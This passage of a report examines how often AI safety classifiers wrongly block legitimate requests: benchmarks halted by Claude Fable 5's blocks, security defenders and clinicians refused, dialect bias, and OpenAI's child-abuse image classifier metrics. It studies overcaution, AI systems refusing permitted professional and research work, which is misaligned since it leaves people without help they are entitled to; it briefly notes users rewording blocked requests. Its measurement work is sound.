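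Blocks also cluster in time. In Claude, a request that triggered a classifier stays in the conversation and can trigger it again, so one engineer might be blocked ten times in an afternoon and a colleague not once all month. Publishing the block rate for the worst-affected 1% of regular users alongside the average would therefore be more informative.

### Benchmarks that ran into the classifier

The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that several professional testing organizations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because its classifiers kept blocking their prompts.

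| Tester or test | How often the safeguards stepped in |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, ten mixed tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Anthropic's own figure was under 5% of sessions. These numbers could all be correct, since benchmarks contain far more hard science than ordinary chats do.

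An overall score can hide a large loss in one field. Vals AI scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Opus must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the GPQA questions.

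The two scores also show how much fallback can help. A scientist who asked those questions in Anthropic's own app would usually have got a correct answer from Opus. On the longer tasks in Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% when Fable did all the work and 17.6% when Opus took over. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that the switch lowered the pass rate. A fair test would give both models the same tasks with the classifiers off, but outsiders couldn't run one.

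Even finding the switches took some work, because Claude Code recorded them in a separate log and not in the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because it didn't want Anthropic to store its secret questions for 30 days.

### Who gets refused, and what they do next

Campbell and colleagues' data on security defenders are some of the clearest evidence of a profession being refused help with its own work. The evidence for medicine is thinner. The small exam test of Fable 5 included medical questions, but exam questions differ from what clinicians ask at work. A doctor might ask about overdoses, sedatives and infectious diseases in one shift, so a proper study would use requests from real shifts and compare them with requests from other professions.

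A classifier can treat the same request differently depending on the user's language or identity. Astroware's early classifier flagged harmless Chinese text, and toxicity classifiers made more mistakes with African American English. Those results don't show how today's chat classifiers treat the same groups. Researchers could test this directly by having native speakers write the same request in several languages or dialects. Machine translation would be cheaper, but the classifier might flag a request because of odd wording in the translation.

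After a block, some people reword the request, and others accept a weaker answer, try another service or give up. A provider can see when a reworded request gets through, although attackers reword theirs too. When a user turns to a competitor, as techtipsy did when he took his security work to an open-weight model, the provider can't see the move, so its data may leave out the people who lose the most.

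The harm also depends on what the service does besides refusing the request. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a warning in ChatGPT for people who try to find child sexual abuse material. ChatGPT will also remove the flagged conversation and pause the user's access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Repeated violations may lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. The reasons to act firmly here are strong, but being wrongly flagged would be much worse for a user than having a chemistry question refused, especially for a survivor describing their own abuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond to such disclosures.

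### Fewer flags, the same catches

With the warning, OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material, free to approved organizations. It also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it works. The card reports tests on stored images and on live traffic separately (OpenAI, 2026), which matters because precision can differ greatly between the two.

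Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On a test set in which half the images are abusive, its precision, the share of flagged images that are actually abusive, is 99.9%. If only one uploaded image in 10,000 is abusive, its precision falls to about 8%. A company that planned its staffing from the test set would expect reviewers to find almost no mistakes, but the reviewers would spend most of their time looking at harmless images.

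OpenAI estimated that on images uploaded by its users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, and wrong flags would fall by more than 48%. For example, if 20 of every 100 images the old tool flagged were abusive, the new one would flag 52 images, and wrong flags would drop from 80 to 32, or by 60%.

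This kind of comparison takes fairly little work, because reviewers only have to check images that at least one of the tools flagged. It can't measure how much abuse both tools missed. Still, Anthropic's announcement of 85% fewer biology fallbacks would have been much more informative if it had included a similar comparison of how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers caught.

Outside companies tested the image classifier too, but their results measure different things and can't meaningfully be averaged. The AI company fal reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is the precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children, which is its recall for that category.

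*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out a gap in the card's results by group. The main detection signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. These misses harm the children in the pictures, whereas wrong blocks harm legitimate users. A lower threshold would catch more abusive images but also flag more harmless family photographs. Better training data might reduce both kinds of error.

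### What the companies publish

Rodriguez and colleagues write that other developers of such image classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their tools do better. They praise OpenAI for revealing the gap and say it should now investigate the cause. Camille François, a co-author, works with ROOST, a nonprofit whose free review software launched with OpenAI's classifier built in, so the praise isn't wholly independent. But the card includes numbers that make OpenAI look bad, which companies seldom volunteer.

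ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes a "tragedy of first movers", in which difficult testing and legal limits on handling abuse images discourage companies from publishing first. Companies may also fear that publishing will expose them to criticism, while competitors that publish nothing avoid it. ROOST tries to counter this with software that displays a model card for every outside tool and leaves fields empty where the developer has supplied nothing.

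For chat and its older relatives, the published figures are patchy.

| Company | What it has published | What those figures leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Live refusal rates for its research classifiers; share of Fable 5 sessions with a fallback at launch; percentage cuts in blocks since then | How many blocked requests were harmless; rates by profession; recall after the August change |
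| OpenAI | Detailed results for the image classifier; more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in one quarter | How many of the referrals were mistaken |
| Google | How Gemini's filter settings work; total spam that Gmail blocks | Gemini's false-positive rate; how much good mail Gmail blocks now |
| Meta | Precision of removals, about 91% on Facebook | Whose posts it wrongly removes |

OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report, on preventing violence, in early 2027, according to Constantin. More referrals or paused accounts could mean that ChatGPT has more dangerous users, that the classifier catches more of them, or that the classifier makes more mistakes. To separate these explanations, the report would need to include how often human reviewers overturned an automatic flag and how many paused accounts OpenAI later restored.

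Companies have a fair reason to keep some of this private. Attackers could use a table of missed attacks by topic to decide where to try first. Data on how often nurses, novelists or Serbian speakers are wrongly blocked would be much less useful to them, since anyone can already check whether a particular request gets through by typing it in.
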